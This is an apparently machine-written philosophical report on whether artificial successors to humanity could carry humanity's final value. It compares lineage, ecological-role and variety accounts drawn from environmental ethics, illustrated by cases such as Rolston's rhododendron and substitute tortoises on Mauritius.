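# Whether AI Successors Could Carry the Non-Instrumental Value of Humanity

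## What the question asks

Many people think a species is worth preserving for its own sake, not just for the food, medicine or pleasure it gives people. Some philosophers think the same of humanity. Whether artificial minds that replaced humanity could carry that value depends on whether the value lies in a line of descent, the role a species plays in its surroundings, the way it appears to an observer, or the capacities of its members. The question belongs to the theory of value and draws on environmental ethics, where philosophers have long argued over what the world loses when a species dies out.

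Suppose the last humans die painlessly in old age, and no children come after them. Artificial minds remain and carry on the sciences, compose music, write novels and argue about right and wrong, often starting from what people left behind. The people are gone, which is a loss on almost any view. The question is whether the world has lost anything else.

The case deliberately involves no killing, so the wrongness of killing cannot explain the sense that something is missing. Suppose too that the machines have experiences and that their lives go well. If they felt nothing, most people could say at once what was missing, and the harder question would never come up.

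Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, call the view that only humans are valuable for their own sake "ethical anthropocentrism". They think this view is mistaken but still common. For anyone who holds it, the answer is no, because a world of machines would contain nothing valuable for its own sake. For everyone else, two questions remain open: whether the machines would matter for their own sake, and whether they would matter in the way that humanity did.

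### Instrumental, final and intrinsic value

A water filter has instrumental value because it provides clean water, which keeps people healthy. An owner who finds a better filter has no reason to keep the old one. Final value, or non-instrumental value, is the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from its usefulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces it by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is perhaps good because it brings them pleasure. The questions eventually lead to something that is just good, and its goodness does not derive from anything further.

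Intrinsic value is final value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. Pleasure is the usual example. If it is good, it is good because of how it feels, whatever surrounds it. In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining the thing existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. He also held that anything exactly like an intrinsically valuable thing must have the same value to the same degree. By that principle, if humanity's value is intrinsic, a successor sufficiently like humanity on the inside has it too, regardless of the successor's origin.

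For most of the twentieth century, philosophers treated "final" and "intrinsic" value as the same idea. Christine Korsgaard distinguished them in 1983, arguing that whether someone values a thing as an end or as a means is a separate question from whether its value comes from inside or outside the thing. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) defends the resulting claim that some final values are not intrinsic. An original painting may be valuable for its own sake partly because a certain artist painted it, which is a fact about its past rather than the arrangement of pigment on the canvas. Another of the paper's examples is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. A pen from the same batch might have all the same internal properties but none of the value that comes from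 the signing.

A sceptic will reply that people value the dress only as a means to a connection with someone they admire. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept that the wish for such a connection may explain how people came to care about the dress, but deny that it shows they care about it only as a means. In their view, Diana's admirers do not simply find the dress useful. Their reply seems right, but while it leaves room for an object to have final value because of its history, it does not prove that any particular dress or pen does.

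Matthes (2013), in *Engaging with the Past*, lists the Parthenon, Gettysburg, the redwood forests and the tea ceremony among the things people often value simply for their history, even when those things are also beautiful or useful. He says people commonly assume that nothing can replace what they value in this way. The reason is that an engineer can give a new object almost any internal property, but nobody can give it an old past. If part of humanity's value lies in its history, a successor could match every human capacity and still lack that part, unless the history is in some sense the successor's own.

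Terminology varies in this literature. Many writers, including Owe and colleagues, use "intrinsic value" for the value something has for its own sake, which this report calls "final value".

### What has the value, and why

The bearer of a value is the thing that has it, and the ground is the feature that gives the thing its value. In the case of the painting, the bearer is the canvas, and the grounds may include its beauty and the fact that the artist painted it. One bearer can have several grounds, and a copyist can reproduce only some of them.

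Naming the ground of a value doesn't make the value instrumental. Someone who thinks humanity matters because people can reason isn't saying that humanity is useful for producing reasoning. Here "because" introduces a feature of humanity, whereas in the filter example it introduced a further goal. The two uses are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes every explanation of final value look like a denial of it.

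Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing can bear value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, Panayot Butchvarov says properties, Roderick Chisholm says states of affairs, and W. D. Ross says facts. The dispute bears directly on humanity. If the bearer is a property, such as being rational, then any rational machine has the same valuable property that people had. If the bearer is the human species, a machine that reasons equally well is a different thing. If the bearer is a fact, the value of Lincoln's pen belongs to the fact that Lincoln signed with it. The signing is part of that fact, so value that seemed to come from outside the pen is internal to its bearer. This changes the label more than the substance, because a new pen still cannot be part of that fact.

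Even if nothing has value unless someone values it, as some theories hold, humanity's value might not vanish with the last person who cared about it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen offer a comparison with chess that helps explain this. A move is legal because of where the pieces stand, although the players' conventions make those positions count. Similarly, people's attitudes might give a thing value without being among the features for which it is valuable. These attitudes can also apply to circumstances other than those in which people hold them, so a thing keeps its value even in a possible world where nobody prefers it. By the same reasoning, a person alive today who thinks that all value comes from valuing can consistently judge that a world after humanity would lack something.

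Not every theory of this family allows that. Owe and colleagues describe theories in which value depends on the views of a chosen group of moral subjects, roughly as a democracy's decisions depend on its voters. They note that artificial minds might qualify for the group and, because digital minds are easy to copy, could come to outvote everyone else. If a theory counted only the views of those alive at the time, humanity's successors would determine humanity's value after human extinction.

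### Transfer and compensation

A value *transfers* if the successor has it for the same reason the original did, so that none of it is lost. A successor *compensates* for a loss if it brings some other value of equal or greater weight. For example, a fire destroys a painting in a gallery, and the curator replaces it with a more beautiful one. If the old painting mattered only for the pleasure it gave visitors, its value has transferred, but if it also mattered as the work of a particular painter, the new painting can at most compensate.

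Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, applies the thought to the Mona Lisa and the Sistine Chapel. If something destroyed them, artists might make even more impressive works, and the total value in the world might recover, but the new works would not fully replace the old. Bradford attributes this to some of the properties that make the originals good, which nothing else could come to have.

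Ordinary usage is looser, and so is some philosophical usage. In *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love*, "compensation" means the cancelling of a loss, as when someone loses a book and receives another copy, and is then as well off as before in every relevant way. A grieving lover cannot get "another one" like that. In the terms used here the book is a case of transfer, since the second copy has the same text and the text was what the owner wanted. (A copy with a dead friend's inscription would be another matter.)

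An argument that settles whether humanity's value would transfer to AI successors may not settle whether succession would be acceptable, because a person can admit that a value does not transfer and still favour succession. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results, can count historical significance as a source of final value and weigh it against everything else. A consequentialist might therefore grant that human extinction would destroy something no machine could have, and still prefer a sufficiently good machine future. On G. A. Cohen's conservatism about value, there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something better could replace it, which counts against such a trade.

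### What the law says about species

Species are the nearest thing to a precedent, since governments already spend money and forbid projects to keep them in existence. In the Endangered Species Act of 1973, the US Congress justified protecting threatened species by their "esthetic, ecological, educational, historical, recreational, and scientific value to the Nation and its people" (U.S. Code, *Congressional findings and declaration of purposes and policy*, 2015).

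On December 3, 2026, the President signed a permitting law that also amends the Act, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The sections on endangered species in the bill as senators introduced it, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), cover matters such as consultation, listing decisions and judicial review, and none is about the findings.

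The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III observes in *Duties to Endangered Species* (1995) that Congress left economic value off the list and blamed extinctions on economic growth "untempered by adequate concern and conservation". In the snail darter case, about a small fish that stood in the way of a dam, the Supreme Court concluded that Congress meant endangered species to have "the highest of priorities". But giving species a high priority is not the same as valuing them for their own sake. Every value on the list is a value to people, and Rolston grants that Congress never said humans have duties to species.

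In contrast, the preamble to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the international treaty on conserving living variety, lists "the intrinsic value of biological diversity" separately from ecological, scientific, recreational and other values much like those in the American list. However, it attributes this intrinsic value to diversity rather than to any single species, and, as a preamble, it gives no argument for the claim.

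Rolston's example of the tidal shore beggar's-tick shows how much difference the missing argument makes. The plant looks much like its relatives, common weeds whose seeds stick to clothing, but it is increasingly endangered. It is unlikely to be a resource for anyone or essential to an ecosystem, so the six values give little reason to save it. Anyone who still thinks its extinction would be a loss needs another reason, and Rolston looks for one in the species' line of descent.

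Humanity's value to people ends when there are no people, so it cannot be what a world of machines lacks. The machines might learn from human remains, but that would be value to the machines. If that world lacks anything besides people, it must be a final value, and the philosopher Johann Frick has argued that humanity has one.

### Four kinds of successor

A successor is any being or population that takes humanity's place after humans are gone. Successors could differ from people in several ways at once, and it helps to hold four of them fixed:

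- **Scenario (a): a new biological species.** Human descendants go on having children and change until they no longer belong to *Homo sapiens*.
- **Scenario (b): uploads.** Minds copied from human brains run on computers, and no biological humans remain.
- **Scenario (c): cultural heirs.** People build AI, human culture forms it, and it carries on much of what people were doing. The case of the painless extinction is of this kind.
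- **Scenario (d): displacement.** AI pushes people aside and continues nothing they cared about.

| Scenario | Biological descent | Copied human minds | Human culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) New species | Continues | No | May continue or fade |
| (b) Uploads | Ends | Yes | Continues, at least at first |
| (c) Cultural heirs | Ends | No | Continues in large part |
| (d) Displacement | Ends | No | Ends |

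Scenario (a) is the least exotic. Rolston remarks that we can expect one species to turn into another over evolutionary time, often gradually. The scenario offers only limited reassurance, because descendants a million years on might have kept no human language, art or moral idea, while the machines of scenario (c) had kept a good deal of all three. Someone who cares about descent and someone who cares about culture could therefore rank the two scenarios in opposite orders. Scenario (d) tests proposed grounds for humanity's value. Its AI may reason superbly, so if that value rested only on the ability to reason, it would transfer in full to the AI that swept humanity away. Some will accept this result, while others will take it as evidence that the ability to reason is not enough to ground humanity's value.

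Comparing these futures with a human one also involves population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its central disputes are about welfare, such as whether adding good lives makes a world better or only improving existing lives does. If humanity has final value, that value would count in addition to the welfare of everyone who lives in each future.

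## Value in a species' line of descent

The tidal shore beggar's-tick is of little use to anyone, so a case for saving it has to rest on something other than usefulness. Rolston first made such a case in *BioScience* in 1985 and restated it in the 1995 article of the same title. He thinks a species is a continuing line of life, that the line itself has value, and that people who end it do a wrong beyond killing its last members.

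### Rolston's argument

Rolston argues that a species is a "living historical form" that exists only in individual organisms but continues from one generation to the next. Each organism inherits the form, lives it out for a while and passes it on. He compares a species to a mountain or a river, which mapmakers find rather than invent. If biologists had made species up to keep their records in order, as mapmakers did with lines of latitude, it would be odd to have duties to one.

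Rolston also says that a species "defends a form of life". Just as an organism resists death, a species resists extinction by reproducing with variation. "Defends" is a figure of speech, since nobody does the defending, but his point is that some events are good for a species and bad for many of its members. *Rolston, Duties to Endangered Species*, a teaching outline of the 1985 paper, lists his examples. A forest fire kills individual aspens, but aspens would die out without fires to restart the forest's growth. Predators kill elk but improve the species. Some genes make most of their carriers slightly less healthy or fertile, but supply the variation that lets later generations adapt. Rolston argues that none of this would make sense if the good of a species were only the sum of its members' good.

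Rolston moves from description to value when he adds that these forms of life are "on the whole, good kinds", a claim he asserts more than he argues for. He writes that all ethicists already hold that one species, *Homo sapiens*, ought to exist, and he sees no reason to stop at one. This overstates the agreement, because some philosophers think human extinction would not be bad. But anyone who thinks humanity has final value as a species must still either find something special about humans or accept that other species, such as those of rhododendron, have final value too.

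Rolston's own example is Chapman's rhododendron. When one plant dies, another grows elsewhere in the pinewoods, and the species could not adapt if the old plants never died. But nothing can replace the last one. Rolston calls ending a species "superkilling" because it destroys the form as well as the individuals. Suppose one developer bulldozes a hundred rhododendrons out of many thousands, and another bulldozes the last hundred. Both kill the same number of plants, but on Rolston's view the second also cuts short a history of many millennia and everything that might have come of it. He considers the duty not to do this strong, but allows that people may override it for pests and disease organisms.

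On this view, a species' lineage has value because it is a form of life with a continuous history. If the last humans died peacefully without children, "superkilling" would be the wrong word, because nobody would have been killed. But the human lineage would still end, and if Rolston is right about what a lineage is worth, its value would be lost.

### Species as historical individuals

Rolston drew on a change in how philosophers of biology thought about species. They had traditionally treated a species as a class, a group defined by a shared trait. Gold, for example, is a class. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, anywhere in the universe, and if every gold atom vanished, new ones could form later. In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued that a species is instead an individual, which in logic means a particular thing with its own place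 in space and time.

On this view, "*Homo sapiens*" is a proper name, like "France". People are parts of the species, roughly as cells are parts of a body, rather than instances of it, and the species has no defining traits. Ghiselin compared species to firms in economics. A firm can replace its staff and change its products while remaining the same firm, whereas a rival that copies everything about it is still a different firm.

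Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, argued that species must be historical entities of this kind to fill their role in evolutionary theory. Natural selection builds on small changes over many generations, so each generation has to come from the one before. Slater and Clatterbuck, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, quote his reason: "There is no replication or reproduction at a distance." Lookalikes on different planets could not evolve together, because nothing would pass between them.

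The essay *what is an individual* illustrates this consequence with an extreme example in the style of *Star Trek*. Suppose that humanoids biologically identical to people turn up on a planet called Arcturus V. They are not *Homo sapiens*, but only because their ancestry is different, so no blood test or brain scan could show it. If humanity's value lies in its line of descent, the humanoids do not have that value. They might have the same sort of value from their own line, and their existence might compensate for the loss of humanity, but humanity's value would not have transferred to them.

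Philosophers who reject parts of the thesis mostly keep this result. Marc Ereshefsky, in *Consilience Historicity and the Species Problem* (2019), thinks that critics of the thesis miss what is most important about it, which is that species are historical. He develops the idea by calling them path-dependent, so that what a species is depends on the particular course of events behind it. Devitt (2018), in *Individual essentialism in biology*, holds that both organisms and species have an essence that is partly internal and partly historical. The Arcturans would pass the internal half of his test and fail the historical half. To count them as human, one would have to define species by internal traits alone. Slater and Clatterbuck note that relatively few people now do, chiefly because the members of real species vary too much genetically. (They do dispute Hull's further claim that an extinct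 species can never return, which matters for attempts to revive one.)

None of this shows that lineages are valuable. Powell (2012), in *On the Nature of Species and the Moral Significance of their Extinction*, accepts that species are lineages but still asks whether their extinction is bad. He points out that every species before the present ones has died out, and he distrusts common-sense intuitions on the question. If lineages do have value, the most we can learn from biology is what would have to continue for that value to continue.

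### Endings with and without descendants

A species can end in different ways. The dodo died out and left no descendants. Other species change until biologists give the later generations a new name, or split into several species. Birds descend from some dinosaurs, although people say that the dinosaurs died out.

Rolston draws a moral distinction from this difference. In natural extinction, he says, a species dies out when it no longer fits its habitat, and others replace it, either because its own line evolves into something new or because related or competing lines take over. Human-caused extinction is "without issue" because people pave the habitat and nothing follows. He likens the first to death by natural causes and the second to murder, and concludes that people have no duty to save a species from natural extinction, except perhaps as a resource for other people.

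The contrast confuses the cause of an extinction with what follows it. Hunters and farmers drove the aurochs, a wild ox, to extinction, yet domestic cattle descend from it. A natural event such as an asteroid strike can end thousands of lines and leave no descendants of any of them. Rolston treats such catastrophes as anomalies and stresses that diversity recovered each time. That recovery is reassuring if one cares about the living world as a whole, but it does not restore the lines that ended, even when a competitor moves into the empty habitat.

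Rolston is ambiguous about what he values. Often it is the particular line, which nobody can restart. Elsewhere it is the process of forming species, whose products he calls valuable "as results of the creative process". Someone who values the process can accept the loss of one species fairly calmly as long as new ones keep forming, but someone who values the line can do so only if it has descendants that carry on its value.

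If the value of a lineage belongs strictly to one species, it disappears when that species evolves into another, even if no generation notices a change. Such a loss is hard to believe in, because it happens on no particular day and deprives nobody of anything. But if the value passes to every descendant species, it is hard to say where it stops. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor, so that ancestor's line would survive human extinction through the chimpanzees. All known life has common ancestors, so on a broad enough view the line continues as long as there are bacteria.

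It is sensible to fix the starting point first. If the human line is what matters, it begins with humans and continues through whatever they become. It excludes chimpanzees, which branched off earlier. This fits Rolston's remark that nature often ends a species by transforming it. It also avoids implying that value could be lost without anyone noticing, or that bacteria belong to the line.

On that reading, humanity's lineage value transfers in full in scenario (a), where human descendants become a new biological species, even if those descendants lose language and live by grazing. Most people would think that something of great worth had disappeared, which suggests that descent is at most part of humanity's value. Some may feel that the grazers would still matter to them as family, but that reason depends on kinship and need not persuade anyone outside the family.

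In the natural turnover Rolston admires, one living line gives way to another within a single process of biological descent. One could describe AI succession as natural turnover too, with a new kind of being replacing an old one, but whether machines could be part of such a line depends on what counts as descent.

### Whether an artefact can belong to a lineage

Synthetic yeast chromosomes are harder to place in a line of descent than machines, which may seem excluded because nobody gives birth to them. Researchers have built working chromosomes for baker's yeast from a known genetic sequence by joining short stretches of DNA into longer blocks and replacing the native material with them. The raw chemicals often come from a manufacturer, so a finished genome could in principle match the yeast's letter for letter without containing anything that was ever in a yeast cell.

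Babcock (2019), in *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?*, asks whether a synthetic yeast genome belongs to the yeast's line of descent. The philosopher Monika Piotrowska says it does not, because a parent must pass some of its own material to its offspring. James Griesemer, who also ties reproduction to shared material, gives the supporting example of a photocopier, which produces copies of a document although no one thinks the document has reproduced. On the other side, Peter Godfrey-Smith points to retroviruses, which cause an infected cell to build new viruses out of the cell's own material. The new viruses look like offspring, though the parent virus supplied none of their parts.

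Babcock argues that the copied genome belongs to yeast's line of descent because its information came from yeast. The laboratory could build that sequence only because yeast already had it. If researchers had hit on the same sequence by luck, the result would have no tie to yeast. So a lineage can pass through machines that are not part of it.

Preston (2008), in *Synthetic Biology*, holds that organisms with genomes built from scratch break with descent through modification and have no causal connection to evolutionary history. He disagrees with Babcock less than he seems to, because he is discussing new genomes designed by humans, while Babcock is discussing copies of an old one. Babcock reports that Hull thought a laboratory-made organism identical to existing ones would join their species only once it had interbred with them.

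An upload could never meet Hull's condition. It doesn't clearly meet Babcock's either, because the copyists transfer the organisation of one person's brain, and the genome that built the brain plays no further part. An upload does have *causal descent*, meaning that it has its features because an earlier thing had them, and it would easily pass the test of the typewriting monkeys. But it continues the human species only if a species can go on without its genes, which is a much stronger claim than Babcock's.

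AI trained on human writing is a more distant case of descent. In training, engineers adjust the numbers inside a program until it predicts human text well, so those numbers depend on what people wrote. This is also causal descent, but it is *cultural descent*, which passes on language, knowledge and habits of argument. Cultural descent has never closely followed genetic descent. An adopted child, for example, can inherit a whole culture from unrelated people.

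| Kind of descent | What passes on | Uploads | AI trained on human writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, with shared material | Genes and physical parts | No | No |
| Genetic, by copying | The genetic sequence | No, unless they also carry on the genome | No |
| Causal | Any feature that depends on the original | Yes, from particular brains | Yes, from a large body of text |
| Cultural | Language, skills, ideas | Yes | Yes, in large part |

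Babcock gives a reason for caution about counting all of these as descent and concluding that AI belongs to the human line. He notes that if transferring information were enough for reproduction, some ordinary uses of language might qualify. He also asks how much information has to pass. Scientists might copy 99 per cent of a genome and guess the rest, or copy 1 per cent and guess the other 99, and no principle seems to determine at what point the line of descent breaks. The same difficulty arises for an AI that learned first from human books and then, for much longer, from its own trial and error.

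Causal descent is also very easy to achieve. The AI of scenario (d), which pushes people aside and continues nothing they cared about, may well have learned from human writing. If causal descent were enough to carry humanity's value, that AI would carry it.

A better answer is that human culture is itself a lineage, distinct from the species. Hull saw that his thesis had implications for "evolutionary" accounts of science. If scientific traditions evolve as species do, then a tradition is also a historical individual, and a theory identical to Darwin's that arose on Arcturus V would belong to a different tradition. AI that learned biology from people and continued the work could belong to the human tradition. Any value in the cultural line might then pass to AI successors, while the value of the biological line, if it has any, would end with the last human.

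### Objections to value in a lineage

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that only individuals with interests can have rights. A species is not an individual of that kind, so it has no right to exist. He still thought people should protect endangered species, but as a duty to future human beings.

This objection still allows a species to have final value, because a thing can have final value without having rights or interests, as a painting may. Rolston himself thinks that the language of rights belongs to persons. Feinberg's own reason for saving species is a duty to future human beings. The question about successors concerns a world with no future human beings, where that duty cannot explain what has been lost.

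Rolston's claim that endangered species "have their own welfare" is more open to objection. *What is the value of a species?* questions whether a species can have interests when it has no desires, purposeful actions or capacity to suffer. A crow's pain is no worse when there are few other crows. Rolston can point again to the aspens and the fire, but that example shows only that fire helps aspens persist. It doesn't settle whether persisting is *good for* the species, in the way that food is good for an elk. A whirlpool persists as long as water flows into it, but nobody thinks the water is good for the whirlpool.

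Sandler (2012), in *The Ethics of Species*, strengthens this objection by denying that species have any value of the kind that rests on interests. He holds that every individual living thing has worth of its own, including things that feel nothing and living things that people have made, and he even extends such worth to some collectives. His denial therefore can't be dismissed as a prejudice in favor of creatures that feel. The objection succeeds against the claim that a species has a welfare, so the case for its value has to rest on its history.

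Species boundaries are also partly conventional. The Mexican duck came off the American endangered list when ornithologists decided it was a type of common mallard, though the ducks themselves had not changed. It would be hard to take seriously a value that depended on such decisions. Rolston answers that a river is real even where its edges are unclear. In *Mystery of Mysteries* (2019), Ereshefsky finds a more exact version of this answer in Darwin, who, on his reading, denied that nature contains a distinct category of species but did not doubt that the particular groups competent naturalists call species exist. There may be no deep fact about what makes one lineage a species and another a variety, though both lineages are real.

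This reply preserves the value of lineages but takes away much of the moral importance of the word "species". Rolston can accept that, since *Rolston, Duties to Endangered Species* also accepts legal protection for subspecies and varieties. Sandler goes further and denies that species boundaries have any objective ethical significance, including the boundary around *Homo sapiens*. That boundary is clear enough today because no close relatives survive to blur it. Scenario (a) would blur it, which is one more reason to trace the value along the line of descent even after its members are given a new species name.

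That leaves history, but a long history does not by itself make a thing valuable. Rolston grants that it may be a fallacy to derive a thing's present value from its origins, but replies that in an ecosystem it is hard to separate what a thing is from the forces that produced and sustain it. He may be right, but a history can explain a plant without making the plant good. The smallpox virus has a line of descent as continuous as the rhododendron's. Rolston could say that the harm the virus does outweighs its value, but many people will find it easier to believe that it never had any. The length of a history cannot be what counts either, because every living lineage goes back to the same beginnings, so the beggar's-tick, the bacterium and the human being have histories of the same length.

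Sandler concludes that natural history gives species no objective final value. He accepts that some species, though not most, have final value because people value them, and people surely value humanity. But he also thinks that belonging to a biological group has no bearing on an individual's moral status. On that view, lacking human ancestors would not lower an AI's moral status.

A defender of lineages can more plausibly appeal to what happened along the line than to its age. Rolston sometimes does this, calling a rare flower "an ecological problem resolved" and Chapman's rhododendron an evolutionary achievement. But this appeal makes the value depend less on descent. The rhododendron's achievement is to live well in the strip between dry pine forest and wet thickets, and another plant might do that too.

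## Value in an ecological role, and whether a substitute can fill it

Living well in a particular place, as the rhododendron does, is partly a matter of a species' ecological role, or what it does in its ecosystem. Value based on a role should be easier to pass on than value based on lineage, and conservationists have already used one animal to fill another's role.

### What an ecological role is

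Species fill ecological roles such as pollinating flowers, spreading seeds, hunting, grazing, breaking down dead matter and building dams. *A Causal-Role Account of Ecological Role Functions* (Morrow 2022) starts from the philosopher Robert Cummins's theory that a part of a system has a function if what it can do helps explain what the whole system can do. Sea otters, for example, eat urchins, which eat kelp. Where otters became scarce on the west coast of North America, urchins multiplied and destroyed kelp forests, so eating urchins is one of the otter's roles. Making a gnawing sound is not one of the beaver's roles, because the sound doesn't help explain anything about its river.

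On Cummins' theory alone, too many things would count as roles. Deer can strip a forest bare when there are too many of them, which helps to explain the forest's decline, but ecologists don't regard overbrowsing as a role of deer. Morrow solves this by requiring that a role stay fairly constant when conditions change. Browsing meets this requirement because deer browse in almost any forest, but overbrowsing doesn't because it happens only where there are too many deer.

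A species can fill an ecological role and still do harm. Some plants take nitrogen from the air and add it to the soil, which helps other plants in many places. In Hawaii, where little of this happens naturally, invasive plants that do it have harmed native forests. So anyone who values a species for its role has to explain why the role is worth filling. The usual answer is that the role serves the ecosystem.

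Morrow's account does not require whatever fills a role to have a particular ancestry. According to *why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function*, Millstein argued in 2020 for a rival account, in which ecological functions arise from coevolution, as interacting species shape each other over generations. On that view, a newcomer without that history might do all the work of a lost species and still not have its function.

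### Membership in a community

The ecologist Aldo Leopold gave the best-known argument for valuing species as members of a larger community. His "land ethic", proposed in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), judges an act by whether it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the biotic community, which includes soils and waters as well as plants and animals. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott developed this into a holist theory, in which the whole community matters morally, not just its individual members. His 1980 essay *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* gives honeybees a greater claim to moral attention than rabbits, which have richer minds but are plentiful and less important to the ecosystem.

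If a bee matters because of what bees do for their ecological community, the community has the final value and the bee is useful to it, even though the word "community" suggests that each member counts. Katz (1985), in *Organism, Community, and the "Substitution Problem"*, saw that if an ecosystem is like an organism, its species are like organs. Just as a surgeon may replace a failing heart valve with a mechanical one, people could then replace a species with another species, or with a machine, as long as the ecosystem kept working. On this view, Katz writes, "what is really important is the role, not the species" (quoted in Mitchell, 1997, *The Value of Natural Kinds from a Kripkean Perspective*).

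Katz thinks such substitutions are wrong and proposes that we see nature as a community rather than an organism. An organ has no life apart from the body, but members of a community are partly independent and can have value of their own as well as a function. Mitchell replies that the two models differ only in degree. Her quotations from Katz suggest a deeper problem, which is that he appeals to origin to explain why a perfect substitute would still be worth less. A natural thing has value partly because it arose through processes that were not "artificially human", and the substitute did not. A football team might value its goalkeeper as a member, but that alone doesn't explain why an equally good goalkeeper would not do. Katz's explanation relies on history again, this time as a preference for what people did not make. That preference would count against any AI successor from the start,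 and we would need a reason to think that being made by people lowers a thing's value.

An ecological role alone gives many species little protection. Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, points out that ecologists no longer think an ecosystem needs every one of its species. Many species perform the same functions as others, and an ecosystem that loses an important one may turn into a different kind of ecosystem, as when prairie becomes forest, instead of collapsing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Environmental Ethics* concludes that conservation should focus more on whole systems and clusters of species than on single populations.

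Persson (2016), in *Option value, substitutable species and ecosystem services*, cites an estimate that an ecosystem could lose 20 to 50 per cent of its species before the losses threatened it. He still argues that replaceable species are worth keeping. When overfishing made cod scarce, many shoppers bought other fish, and Persson thinks this shows how lucky they were to have the choice. He says replaceable species have "option value" because conditions change, and a substitute that is inferior now may later be the only species left to fill the role. He grants that this never makes a replaceable species as useful as an irreplaceable one. Option value is also instrumental, like the value of a spare tyre. Persson believes that species have final value too, but he doesn't derive it from their roles.

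### Bradley on contributory value

In *The Value of Endangered Species* (2001), the philosopher Ben Bradley argued that a species can be valuable without being either useful or valuable in itself. *The Problem of Value in an Ethics of Species* (2009) explains his idea through a painting. A dab of paint may be ugly on its own, yet the painting is better with it. The dab is part of the painting, whereas a brush is a tool for producing it. The dab's value is *contributory*, meaning that it lies in what a part adds to the value of a whole.

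For Bradley, the whole is the world, and a species adds variety to it. He relies on a principle from the philosopher Franz Brentano, the *bonum variationis* or "good of variety", which holds that a combination of different things is better than a combination of similar ones, if all else is equal. Thomas Aquinas made a related point centuries earlier when he wrote that an angel is better than a stone, but it does not follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone.

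This gives even the tidal shore beggar's-tick some value, although no ecosystem depends on it. It also explains why losing the last alligator would be worse if alligators were the last reptiles. It doesn't require a species to have interests or welfare. Strictly, though, the final value belongs to the varied world, and each species shares in it only as part of that world.

The account still makes species replaceable. If engineers designed a new weed as distinctive as the beggar's-tick and released it on the day the old one died out, the world would be no less varied. The value would transfer, because the new weed would contribute to that variety as the old one did. (If the new weed arrived a century late, the world would be worse in the meantime.) Many people will still feel that something has been lost. The account also seems to imply that we have a reason to manufacture species for the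 sake of variety, which they may doubt. Owe and colleagues mention that the philosopher Joachim Boldt looked for an obligation to create synthetic organisms on such grounds and found no direct support for one.

It is also unclear why variety should be good. Owe and colleagues point out that a happy ant and a miserable ant are more varied than two happy ants, but hardly better. Bradley could restrict the principle to combinations of good things, which would exclude the miserable ant. But then a species would already have to be good for its difference from the others to add value, so variety alone would no longer explain the species' value.

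### Giant tortoises on Ile aux Aigrettes

According to Mitchell, Katz admitted that nobody had really carried out the substitution he worried about. Conservationists came close in 2000 on Ile aux Aigrettes, a 25-hectare island off Mauritius that ebony forest once covered. Settlers wiped out the island's giant tortoises, and people cut the ebony for firewood until the early 1980s. The trees did not grow back where loggers had cleared them, because no animal left on the island was big enough to eat ebony's large fruit and spread the seeds.

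Scientific American's *Tortoises to the Rescue* reports that scientists brought four giant tortoises to the island from the Aldabra atoll in the Seychelles, and that 19 introduced tortoises roamed there by 2009. In *Resurrecting extinct interactions with extant substitutes*, Griffiths, Hansen and colleagues (2011) mapped every adult ebony on the island in 2007 and found 3,518, with large bare areas in the north and east. The University of Bristol's *Giant tortoises show rewilding can work* reports that the tortoises ate the fruit and carried the seeds into the heavily logged areas, where new seedlings became widely established. Passing through a tortoise also improved the seeds' germination.

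On nearby Round Island, conservationists released Aldabra tortoises and Madagascan radiated tortoises in 2007, this time mainly as grazers. Griffiths and colleagues reported in 2013 that the tortoises ate most of the invasive plants, generally left the native ones alone, and controlled weeds more cheaply than hand weeding. The team warned that the vegetation could change in several different ways over the long term.

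The extinct Mauritian tortoises belonged to a different genus, so the Aldabra tortoises do not continue their line. The Aldabra tortoises and this ebony also did not shape each other's evolution, so on Millstein's account the tortoises may lack the function of seed disperser. The seedlings still grew, so the new tortoises benefit the ebony as the old ones did, at least for now. Ebony grows slowly, and the seedlings have not yet become a forest.

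Suppose the forest recovers completely. If the native tortoises had been valuable only for their role, their extinction would then leave nothing to regret. Few people would say that, and the conservationists on Mauritius do not describe the native tortoises as having come back. The regret might come from the end of a lineage, the loss of the animals' appearance or the way settlers treated them, for example, but it is not about the role, because a substitute now fills it.

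### The whitebark pine

The whitebark pine, a tree of high mountains in western North America, survives, but its ecological role is disappearing. This is the reverse of what happened on Ile aux Aigrettes, where a role returned without its original species. The pine's cones do not open by themselves. A bird called Clark's nutcracker pries out the seeds and buries them, and some of those it never retrieves grow into trees. Bears also eat the seeds, often by raiding squirrels' stores. An introduced fungus and outbreaks of bark beetles have killed so many trees that in some areas too few cones remain to attract the birds.

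Christopher Preston wrote about the whitebark pine in 2021. In *The ethics of species extinctions*, Wienhues, Baard and colleagues quote his account of what such a "functional" extinction takes away: "Not a loss of life, but a loss of arrangement". Whitebark pines still exist, but in the worst-affected places a set of relationships among the tree, the bird and the bear has gone.

If only lineages had value, little would be lost as long as a few healthy trees survived in a botanical garden. Most people would think that a poor way to save the species, and the role account explains why. But Preston's case doesn't show that any tree with nourishing seeds could take the pine's place without loss. He objects to people rearranging ecological relationships, and planting a foreign tree would rearrange them further. If the value lies in a particular arrangement, it may matter which species are in it.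 Foresters who breed whitebark pines that resist the fungus can restore the original species to its role, which planting a substitute can't do.

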